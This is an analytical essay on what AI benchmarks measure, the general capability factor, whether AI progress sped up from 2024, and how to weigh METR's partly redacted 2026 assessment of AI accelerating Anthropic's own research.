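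Nobody designed AI benchmarks so that each skill appears in each format, and their builders often use words such as "reasoning" loosely. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to these conditions in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. They dropped eight that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings, and compared the rankings on the other 48.

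Capability benchmarks converged well, but those for different concepts often agreed as strongly as those for the same one. The exception was summarisation.

Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which questions a model would get right, first from one ability score per model and then from a separate score for each benchmark. They judged the predictions by the chance that a right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. Separate scores raised this chance by an average of 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, compared with 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark. Reasoning and knowledge tests were therefore no easier to tell apart than two tests of reasoning.

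The method can detect a difference when there is one. Some benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and others test whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. For pairs with one benchmark of each kind, separate scores raised the chance by 0.062.

Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively. This doesn't prove that they are badly made, since a word like "bias" covers many things. But at least one popular bias benchmark, BBQ, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. A BBQ question might describe a man and a woman who go to the gym, then ask who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests.

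Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format also predicted agreement, about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues compared only tests that use an AI judge with tests that don't, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer predicted closer agreement. This is good evidence that AI judges introduce a shared influence on scores, but its size is less certain because the formats aren't spread evenly across the concepts. The study left out tasks with more than one turn, so it doesn't directly cover tests of agents such as METR's.

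Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the weak separation between capability concepts could also arise because one general ability strongly affects every score. Tests of different skills would then agree closely even if each were well designed.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and suggested that a single general intelligence was responsible. Researchers look for something similar in AI with factor analysis and related methods. In one of these, principal component analysis, a computer finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If there are k tests and every pair has a correlation of r, the share that this sum accounts for is:

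share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79. The formula gives a share of 81%, close to the actual share of 79%. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the share would have been about 8%. A large share is therefore mostly another way of saying that the benchmarks are strongly correlated, and it doesn't explain why they are.

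Other studies have also found one large factor. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one among 591 language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one in widely used benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) found one in tests of creativity. The methods differ, so small differences between the percentages mean little:

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation from the largest factor |
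|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 kinds of creative task | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The figure is typically 40–60% in human tests. Epoch also found a lower share for AI, about half, when it analysed the data behind its own index.

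Researchers agree less about how many smaller factors there are. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, but that up to three factors are larger than chance would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

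Zhu's paper shows how two reasonable methods can disagree. Four of its twelve benchmarks are meant to reflect paid work, and Zhu tested whether they measure anything the others don't. With the first method, they formed no factor of their own. With the second, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the work benchmarks, while three factors accounted for 81%. The gain was similar for most of the other benchmarks, so the scores seem to have more than one dimension, but not one specific to paid work. With only 96 model configurations, the first method could easily have missed a small second factor. However, three factors had no advantage when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

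Krakauer calculated that scores on five benchmarks vary in only about 1.2 independent directions. The effective number of measurements is a different quantity, which depends on how much error the tests share.

### One ability, one recipe or one style of testing

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability controls how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a company that improves that ability improves the model on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so companies work on all the skills at once.

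Including models of different ages is enough to create a general factor. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models released at the same time, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 5 points. Average scores on both skills rise together over the years, and these averages have a standard deviation of 15 points across release periods. Across all the models, the correlation between the two skills is 15² / (15² + 5²), or 0.9.

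Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, and the largest factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu did something similar, the largest of three factors fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the variation that the benchmarks share, though the uncertainty was wide enough that the true change could be zero. A large factor remained in both cases, so time doesn't fully explain it. Removing the trend also removes real progress, because later models are better.

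Model size is also part of the explanation. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor on their leaderboard rises strongly with the number of parameters. Zhu reports that when Kearns adjusted scores on the same leaderboard for size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Larger models might have more of a single ability, or they might have room for more separate skills. Similarly, a company with more money, better data and more chips could lead its rivals in many unrelated skills. The factor that remains after removing the time trend is therefore compatible with both of Epoch's worlds.

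Differences between companies favour the contingent explanation. Besides the general factor, Epoch found a second pattern in its data, which it called "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general level would suggest on tasks that involve acting on a computer, and worse on vision and very hard mathematics. Ho and colleagues had similarly found that Claude models scored above their predicted level in software repair and below it on a test that uses images, while Google's models showed the reverse. If a single ability controlled everything, companies could not specialise like this. But the second pattern was only borderline statistically significant, so Epoch treats it as weak evidence.

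The results for creativity also fit poorly with the deep view. *AGC-Bench* still found a creativity factor after removing the part that fluid reasoning could explain. Models therefore seem to differ in creativity in ways that reasoning skill doesn't account for.

Krakauer found that the general factor has become weaker. It accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 onward. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence that companies have started to specialise.

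Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from a shared style of testing, especially where an AI judge marks the answers. Hardy and colleagues found that some pairs of questions remained related even after controlling for general ability and for the benchmark each question came from. When they shuffled the questions at random among the benchmarks, their more flexible statistical models could still fit the data well. Benchmark labels therefore only partly show which questions belong together.

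The general factor can also be a poor guide to which models are best. Only one model in the top 1% of Hardy's leaderboard remained in the top 1% when the researchers ranked models by the general factor, after adjusting for influences such as who had submitted the model.

On this evidence, a common training recipe that companies apply at different scales explains the general factor at least as well as a single ability does. If a single ability is the right explanation, a rise in forty benchmarks would be good evidence of improvement in an untested skill that companies had ignored, but if the common recipe is, the rise would mostly show that companies had trained for those forty.

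Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual, with questions that haven't leaked, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. Outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data. A company could run a cleaner experiment by training a model further in one subject and measuring how much it improved in the others.

### The capability index and the time horizon

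People often cite the agreement between Epoch's index and METR's time horizon as evidence that both measure something real. In Ho and colleagues' test on held-out models, the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the log horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data.

Some of this agreement comes from the long period the models cover. METR's figures go back to GPT-2, from 2019, and Epoch AI warns that models released so many years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The relationship is weaker within a single year. Among 16 models released in 2025 for which Epoch has published both figures, the index accounts for about 68% of the variation in the log horizon, even though both measures rose steeply that year. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher on the index than Claude Opus 4 (146 versus 143), but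 its horizon was less than half as long (39 minutes versus 86).

So the two measures have a lot in common but can disagree about particular models. Whether the overlap reflects ability or a shared error matters most when both trends change at the same time.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch first reported a speed-up after fitting two connected straight lines to the best index scores from the end of 2021 to the end of 2025. The best score rose by about 8.3 points a year before the lines met in April 2024, and by about 15.5 points a year afterwards. The second rate was 1.85 times the first, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 3.1. METR's time horizon showed a smaller speed-up, of 40%, from October 2024.

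Epoch connects the change with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The first one in its data, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, after the bend in the index trend. The 90% interval for the date of the bend ends in August. These dates don't rule out the connection, because Epoch's method required the trend lines before and after the bend to meet. With that requirement, a sudden jump in scores in September could have produced a best-fitting bend at an earlier date.

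In April 2026 Epoch AI repeated the analysis in a way that allowed for a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and compared how well the curves predicted later results. For the index, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch didn't settle on a precise rate. A single straight line fitted best for the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, where models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools.

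Three of the four measures agree, but they aren't independent, which weakens the support they provide. The mathematics index uses some of the same tests as the capability index, and all three lean towards programming and mathematics. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way in subjects where answers are harder to check. It also points out that companies made several changes at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so it's impossible to tell from the data which ones mattered.

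Sceptics who doubt that AI measures have a reliable scale suggest that progress appears to have sped up because the tests changed. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which reasoning models are good at. Suppose models improve at constant rates of 10 points a year in reasoning and 5 in knowledge. An index that weights the two equally rises by 7.5 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight of reasoning to 80%, the index rises by 9 points a year, and progress seems to have sped up by 20%.

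Newer benchmarks also seem to separate models more sharply. In the fitted index, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about twice without a setting that pulls the estimates together. METR's task set has a similar divide. About a quarter of it consists of very short actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks, which should separate models more sharply because they need many correct steps in a row. On this account, models improved at a steady pace while moving on to tests that separate them more sharply, and that change in tests caused the same error in both the index and the time horizon.

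The other two measures fit this account loosely. The mathematics index has only one main benchmark from before 2024, and that benchmark's discrimination is 30–40% lower than the others'. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so it has no such join, and it shows no bend.

The index should correct for differences in discrimination if all the benchmarks have curves of the same shape. If this correction failed completely, a 1.5-fold change in discrimination would account for much of the 1.85-fold speed-up, and a twofold change would account for all of it. If the correction worked even half as well as intended, a substantial part of the speed-up would remain. Nobody has shown how well it works. The correction also can't remove the extra weight that new tests give to reasoning.

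The timing is a problem for the sceptics' account of METR's tasks. In Epoch's published data, GPT-4 already averaged 36% in March 2023, so the best models had gone beyond the shortest quarter of the tasks a year and a half before the bend that Epoch found. The change from short to long tasks may be gradual, because models can fail some short tasks while completing longer ones, but it still fits a bend in 2023 better than one in late 2024.

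WeirdML is inconclusive because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to establish the earlier rate. The capability index had more than two years of data before its bend, and the 90% interval for its earlier rate was still 6 to 11 points a year. With one year of equally noisy data, the interval would be about 3.5 times as wide, running from roughly zero to 17, and a doubling in speed could easily go unnoticed.

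Both sides can also explain the straight line. Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained their models for WeirdML's unusual restrictions, and the sceptics expect no bend on a test that stays the same. The result is likely under either account, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The speed-up in programming and mathematics seems more likely to be real than to be entirely a product of the tests, mainly because the sceptics' explanation fits METR's dates badly. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, and none of the four measures can show that it extended to other kinds of work.

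### How to tell the two accounts apart

The most direct test is to recalculate the index with benchmarks that have similar discrimination and the same mix of subjects before and after 2024. If the bend remained at nearly its present size, a change in the tests could not have caused it. Suitable benchmarks are hard to find because few can distinguish between 2022 models without being saturated by 2025 models.

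Researchers could run a similar check on METR's data by leaving out the very short actions and estimating the trend from the longer tasks alone. The sceptics would expect a steeper line without a bend, while a real speed-up should still produce a bend. Models from before 2023 completed so few of the longer tasks that their horizons would be very uncertain, but any bend in late 2024 should still be visible.

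Researchers could also test the same models with reasoning switched on and off, using old and new benchmarks of similar difficulty. If reasoning helped about equally on both sets, the new benchmarks would favour reasoning models no more than the old ones do. If it helped only on the new ones, much of the apparent speed-up could come from the choice of tests.

Running more models from 2022 and 2023 on WeirdML would also be fairly cheap, since many are still available to download. A bend in the line would be evidence against the sceptics, because the test itself would not have changed. If the line stayed straight, Epoch's explanation that companies didn't train for such tasks would still be possible. To learn whether progress sped up more generally, researchers would need tests of other kinds of work, with secret questions and human graders, that cover models from both periods.

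## Reading a set of figures from one company

By the end of 2026, counts of code, staff polls and test scores all suggested that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and an outside assessment by METR reached a similar conclusion. But nearly all of these figures come from the company's own records and employees, so a reader who treats each one as separate evidence will be too confident. It's safer to read them in six steps:

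1. State the claim, and the rival accounts that might be true instead.
2. Restore each figure's context, including what it compares, over what period and with what uncertainty.
3. Trace the data, tasks, graders and respondents behind it.
4. Group the figures that share a source.
5. Ask how probable each group of figures is under each account.
6. Look for a measure that would disagree if the claim were false.

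The claim here is that AI made Anthropic's models improve much faster in 2026 than they would have without it. This claim has two parts, that progress sped up and that AI was the cause, and a figure can support one without supporting the other. The models might have improved faster mainly because Anthropic hired more researchers or had one very good idea. Or progress might hardly have sped up, and only seem faster because the tests changed or the earlier period was unusually slow.

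### What METR was able to examine

Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic invited METR to look at its internal data while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

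The access was better than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received a chance to try the models themselves. METR chose its own methods and wrote its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication.

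Anthropic used that right extensively. METR disclosed on 5 November that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Readers can't see several key measures, the estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms are improving, or the details of what might slow the company down. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. So the redacted pages probably wouldn't settle the matter.

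Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

### The index behind the estimate

Most of the evidence that readers can see is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks with Epoch's public data, so a value on Anthropic's index can't be compared with one on Epoch's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines, as Epoch did for its own index, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

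METR estimated this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, particularly about how task difficulty is distributed, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The wider range is therefore the better guide, and a ratio at its lower end would mean almost no acceleration. The assumptions matter so much partly because the newest models have saturated many of the benchmarks.

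A single jump can also look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose an index rises steadily by 10 points a year, apart from an 8-point jump one April. The index would rise by about 18 points over the twelve months around that jump, so progress would seem to have sped up by a factor of 1.8 even though the usual pace had not changed.

According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone fit a one-time jump at Mythos, but the unreleased models don't, because they kept improving at the faster pace. Adding the newest models raised the estimate from Anthropic's earlier figure of about 1.7 to METR's 1.9. This is the clearest case of inside access changing the conclusion that the public evidence supported.

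Unreleased models have no release date, so METR used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. The dates need to be consistent. If METR had dated old models by their public release and new ones by their internal release three months earlier, a year of progress would have appeared to take nine months, and METR would have overstated the recent pace by a third.

### Why the figure falls to 1.4

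When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap, that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Suppose Anthropic's index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier figures missed some progress and the true rate before October 2025 was 13.6 points a year, Anthropic sped up by a factor of only about 1.4. But if its rivals had trained their models for the benchmarks, their earlier progress would look faster than it was. Including them in the estimate would then hide part of a real change at Anthropic, and 1.9 would be closer to the truth.

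Researchers could test these readings by giving older models from several companies a set of tasks that nobody had trained for. If Anthropic's models improved faster on those tasks than on its index, the index understated the company's earlier progress. If the other companies' models improved more slowly on those tasks than on the usual benchmarks, tuning is the better explanation. Both could be partly true. Until someone runs the test, it's better to quote 1.4 and 1.9 together than to choose one.

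### How much of the speed-up to credit to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the overall ratio is 1.9, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7.

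The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the cause. It tracked individual employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Hiring can't explain this, because the study compared each employee's later work with their own earlier work. But people often adopt a tool when they have a task that suits it, so the tool may not account for the whole rise. Output here means things like code, sales and contracts processed, not better models.

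By August, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. This isn't equivalent to adding six employees for each existing one, because an agent's hour might produce a week's worth of useful code or nothing at all, and somebody has to direct and check the work. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

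Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more direct measure, the share of AI research and development that AI leads. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. They might overrate work done by a similar model, or miss work that leaves little written trace, such as a conversation in which two researchers drop a bad idea. Either error would make the estimate of Claude's share too high.

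If the method stayed the same, a moderately biased rater couldn't have produced all of the rise from under 1% to 26%. Extrapolating the rise is much riskier, because two points can't show which curve it follows. Claude's share would reach half in February 2027 on a straight line, but in October 2026 on an S-shaped curve through the same two points (taking the first as 1%). The share would also grow more slowly if the remaining work were harder to hand over.

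### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in that version and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

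METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was therefore accurate, but it would have been just as accurate for a factor of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than any realistic uncertainty. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2, which would be very precise for a quantity like this, there would still be a 44% chance that the true value was above two. A company that must act when it passes a threshold has a reason to care which side it is on, but the data aren't precise enough to tell. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, and also considered it plausible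 that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A reader of both public statements could have worked out that the company's estimate was roughly between 1.5 and 2, but not that it was so close to 2.

### What the staff reported

METR had criticised Anthropic's use of staff opinion before. The company's February 2026 risk report cited an internal survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR replied that the survey was little evidence of the level of risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In its summary of the results, Anthropic had also counted one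 missing answer as a "no".

The miscount probably did less harm than the small sample. If 15 people answer such a survey and none thinks the model could replace a researcher, the share of all staff who think so could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Wrongly adding a sixteenth "no" lowers that limit only to 17%.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report of such automation suggested the same. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

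The staff reports from October are weaker still. Anthropic employees voted with emoji reactions in informal polls on the company's Slack. On average, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

The average in a poll like this can be far from what most people chose. If nine people choose 5 and one enthusiast chooses 75, the mean is 12. Slack reactions are normally visible to colleagues, so later voters may have followed earlier ones. People who had little to report may not have voted.

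The question was also about speed. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median gain was 3-fold in speed but only 1.4- to 2-fold in value. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, a 12-fold gain in speed would mean a gain in value of about 6- to 8-fold. The ratio may well be different there, but there is no good reason to read the 12 as a gain in value.

### How Cotra arrives at a tenfold gain

Cotra reaches a similar number by a different route, starting from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace. In Cotra's model, a company's models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to provide all of the acceleration. Let *a* be the share of past progress that came from algorithms. Then:

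speed-up of algorithms = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / a

If algorithms provided half of past progress, they now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they provided two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra also suggests 2.5 to 3 times, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas formula, so to find better algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computing power, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast (2² to 3²).

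The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose that at the old pace the effort needed for each new improvement doubled every year, and that the company hired quickly enough to keep up. After six months at 2.5 times the old pace, researchers have made 15 months' worth of the easier discoveries. The effort needed has grown 2.4-fold, but hiring has provided only 1.4 times as much, so AI has to make up a further factor of 1.7. That raises the required speed-up from 2.5², or 6.25, to about 10.5. Cotra settles on about ten and stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

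Ten is a very large number for this quantity. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. That is different from giving each researcher ten assistants, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. When Anthropic published its poll about Mythos Preview, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the company's models were giving even a fourfold gain of this kind.

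### Whether the ten and the twelve support each other

Cotra finds the match with the staff's 12-fold estimate surprisingly close. The two numbers come from mostly different data. The calculation needs only the twofold acceleration, and benchmark scores alone give 1.9, so staff opinion can't have contributed much to that figure. Staff opinion may have contributed more to METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration, since METR interviewed employees and saw the company's own analyses of how much AI was helping them. Without that view, the calculation would show how much researchers had sped up for any reason, including hiring.

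The bigger problem is that the calculation could have matched almost any poll. Squaring magnifies every uncertainty in the acceleration. The table shows the result before the allowance for harder ideas, if algorithms provided half of past progress:

| Overall speed-up | Gain in researchers' work, if AI caused all of the acceleration | If AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 3.2 | 2.7 |
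| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| 2.8 (top of the confidence interval) | 21 | 15 |

A poll average of 4 or 20 would also have fallen within this range. The choice of formula matters just as much. Under Greenblatt's formula, which relates researchers' speed directly to overall progress, a 3.5-fold gain is enough to double the pace, and a true 12-fold gain would have made progress almost four times as fast, which is more than METR observed. Cotra also knew the staff figure when publishing the estimate of ten. A prediction made before the poll would have been a better test, though this is no reason to suspect that Cotra adjusted the calculation to fit.

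Claude's 26% share of research allows a separate check. Suppose it means 26% of the time the work would once have taken. Even if Claude did its part instantly, the remaining 74% would limit the gain to a factor of 1.35, unless people also did their part faster. For a tenfold gain, people would have to do the work they still lead at least 7.4 times as fast as before. AI can help with that work too, so this isn't impossible, and Claude's share had probably grown by October. But people would have to become far faster at reading results, planning and making decisions, where Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck.

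Employees could also answer the poll accurately even if the company's research sped up much less than their own work. The company still has to wait for computing power, and, as Brinsa points out, it may run ten quick experiments that all fail. The close match between ten and twelve adds very little to what the index already showed.

### Grouping the figures

Most of the figures belong to one of four groups:

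| Group | Main figures | What the figures have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on Anthropic's index | 1.9 for Anthropic, 1.4 with other developers, Cotra's tenfold gain | Mostly internal benchmarks, with tasks that are easy to score |
| Staff opinion | The March poll of 130 people, the Slack polls, the interviews | Anthropic employees, who have to imagine working without AI |
| Records of work | Code per engineer, agent hours, Claude's 26% share | Company logs, with Claude models as raters for the 26% |
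| METR's own tests | Time horizons of public models | METR's tasks and graders, again mostly with checkable answers |

METR based its twofold estimate and its 80% figure on several kinds of evidence, so neither belongs in a single row. Some of that evidence is already in the table, and a reader who also counts METR's figures will count it twice. Cotra's estimate is in the first row because it is calculated from the measured acceleration and is not a separate observation. Similarly, Kwa's estimate that AI more than doubled researchers' output belongs with the records of work because it is calculated from the code count.

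Suppose a reader starts by giving equal odds to the three accounts and assigns the following invented probabilities to the first three groups:

| Result | AI caused most of a real speed-up | Other causes did | There was little real speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The index rises nearly twice as fast | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| Staff report large gains from AI | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Records show AI doing much more of the work | 90% | 60% | 60% |
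| Probability of each account afterwards | 61% | 32% | 7% |

The index is the main evidence against the account in which there is little real speed-up, but it can't separate the effect of AI from other causes. Staff opinion and work records help a little with that. However, staff would probably report large gains even if AI hadn't sped them up, since the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. A company full of AI enthusiasts would also use more agents and produce more code even if its models improved no faster.

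In this example, the last two groups together favour AI over other causes by about 1.9 to 1. A reader who treated the three staff figures and three work records as six independent results would count each group's ratio three times and get 7 to 1. Even 1.9 may be too high, because one fault could affect both groups. For example, employees who see charts of rising AI use every week may give higher answers in polls.

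### A measure that could disagree

METR measures time horizons on its own tasks, so a fault in Anthropic's benchmarks would not affect them. Kinniment and colleagues put the latest doubling time at 3.6 months. In January, METR's David Rein had put it at about four months for models from 2024 onwards, so the pace has increased by only about 11%. If progress had doubled in speed and horizons had kept the same relation to the index, they should have been doubling about every two months.

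This is some evidence against a twofold acceleration across the industry, and it fits the ratio of 1.4 for all developers better than 1.9. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because METR tested public models from several companies and the 3.6 months could average over a period that began before the acceleration. The task set has also changed. METR could get a much more relevant result by running its tasks on Anthropic's unreleased models and dating each model by when employees got access. If the horizons of those models rose no faster after October 2025 than before, the acceleration on Anthropic's index would probably come from the index's benchmarks.

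Such a test still wouldn't show the cause. To find it, Anthropic could choose some research teams at random to use last year's models for a few weeks, then compare how many useful improvements each group found. The teams with older models should fall well behind if AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, but the difference should be small if hiring is. The company would lose some progress during the experiment, and teams might share results.

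### What outside access repaired

With its access, METR corrected several problems that outsiders could not have corrected alone. It added the unreleased models that made a single jump less plausible, ruled out training compute as the cause, and revealed that "not yet by a factor of 2" described an estimate of nearly 2. It also published the analyses that gave 1.1 and 1.4, which a company promoting its own progress might have left out.

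Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. So the result doesn't look like researchers finding what they expected, and people who expect a low figure usually look hard for mistakes when they get a high one.

But METR was analysing Anthropic's data. If the internal benchmarks have a fault, a careful outsider who uses the same scores will reproduce it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it's uncertain how far the findings apply to more complex work. Trying the unreleased models on messy tasks would have helped with both problems.

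METR also could not share everything it learned. It wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. His agreement adds little independent support, because he and METR had seen much of the same evidence.

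Anthropic also controlled part of what METR could investigate. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed all this, and acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

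Anthropic now plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Several groups working separately would be more likely to catch a mistake in the analysis, and readers would no longer have to rely on one organisation's judgement of evidence they can't see. But if all the groups used the same internal scores, any error in those scores would affect all their analyses. To avoid that, at least one group would have to test the unreleased models on tasks Anthropic didn't choose.
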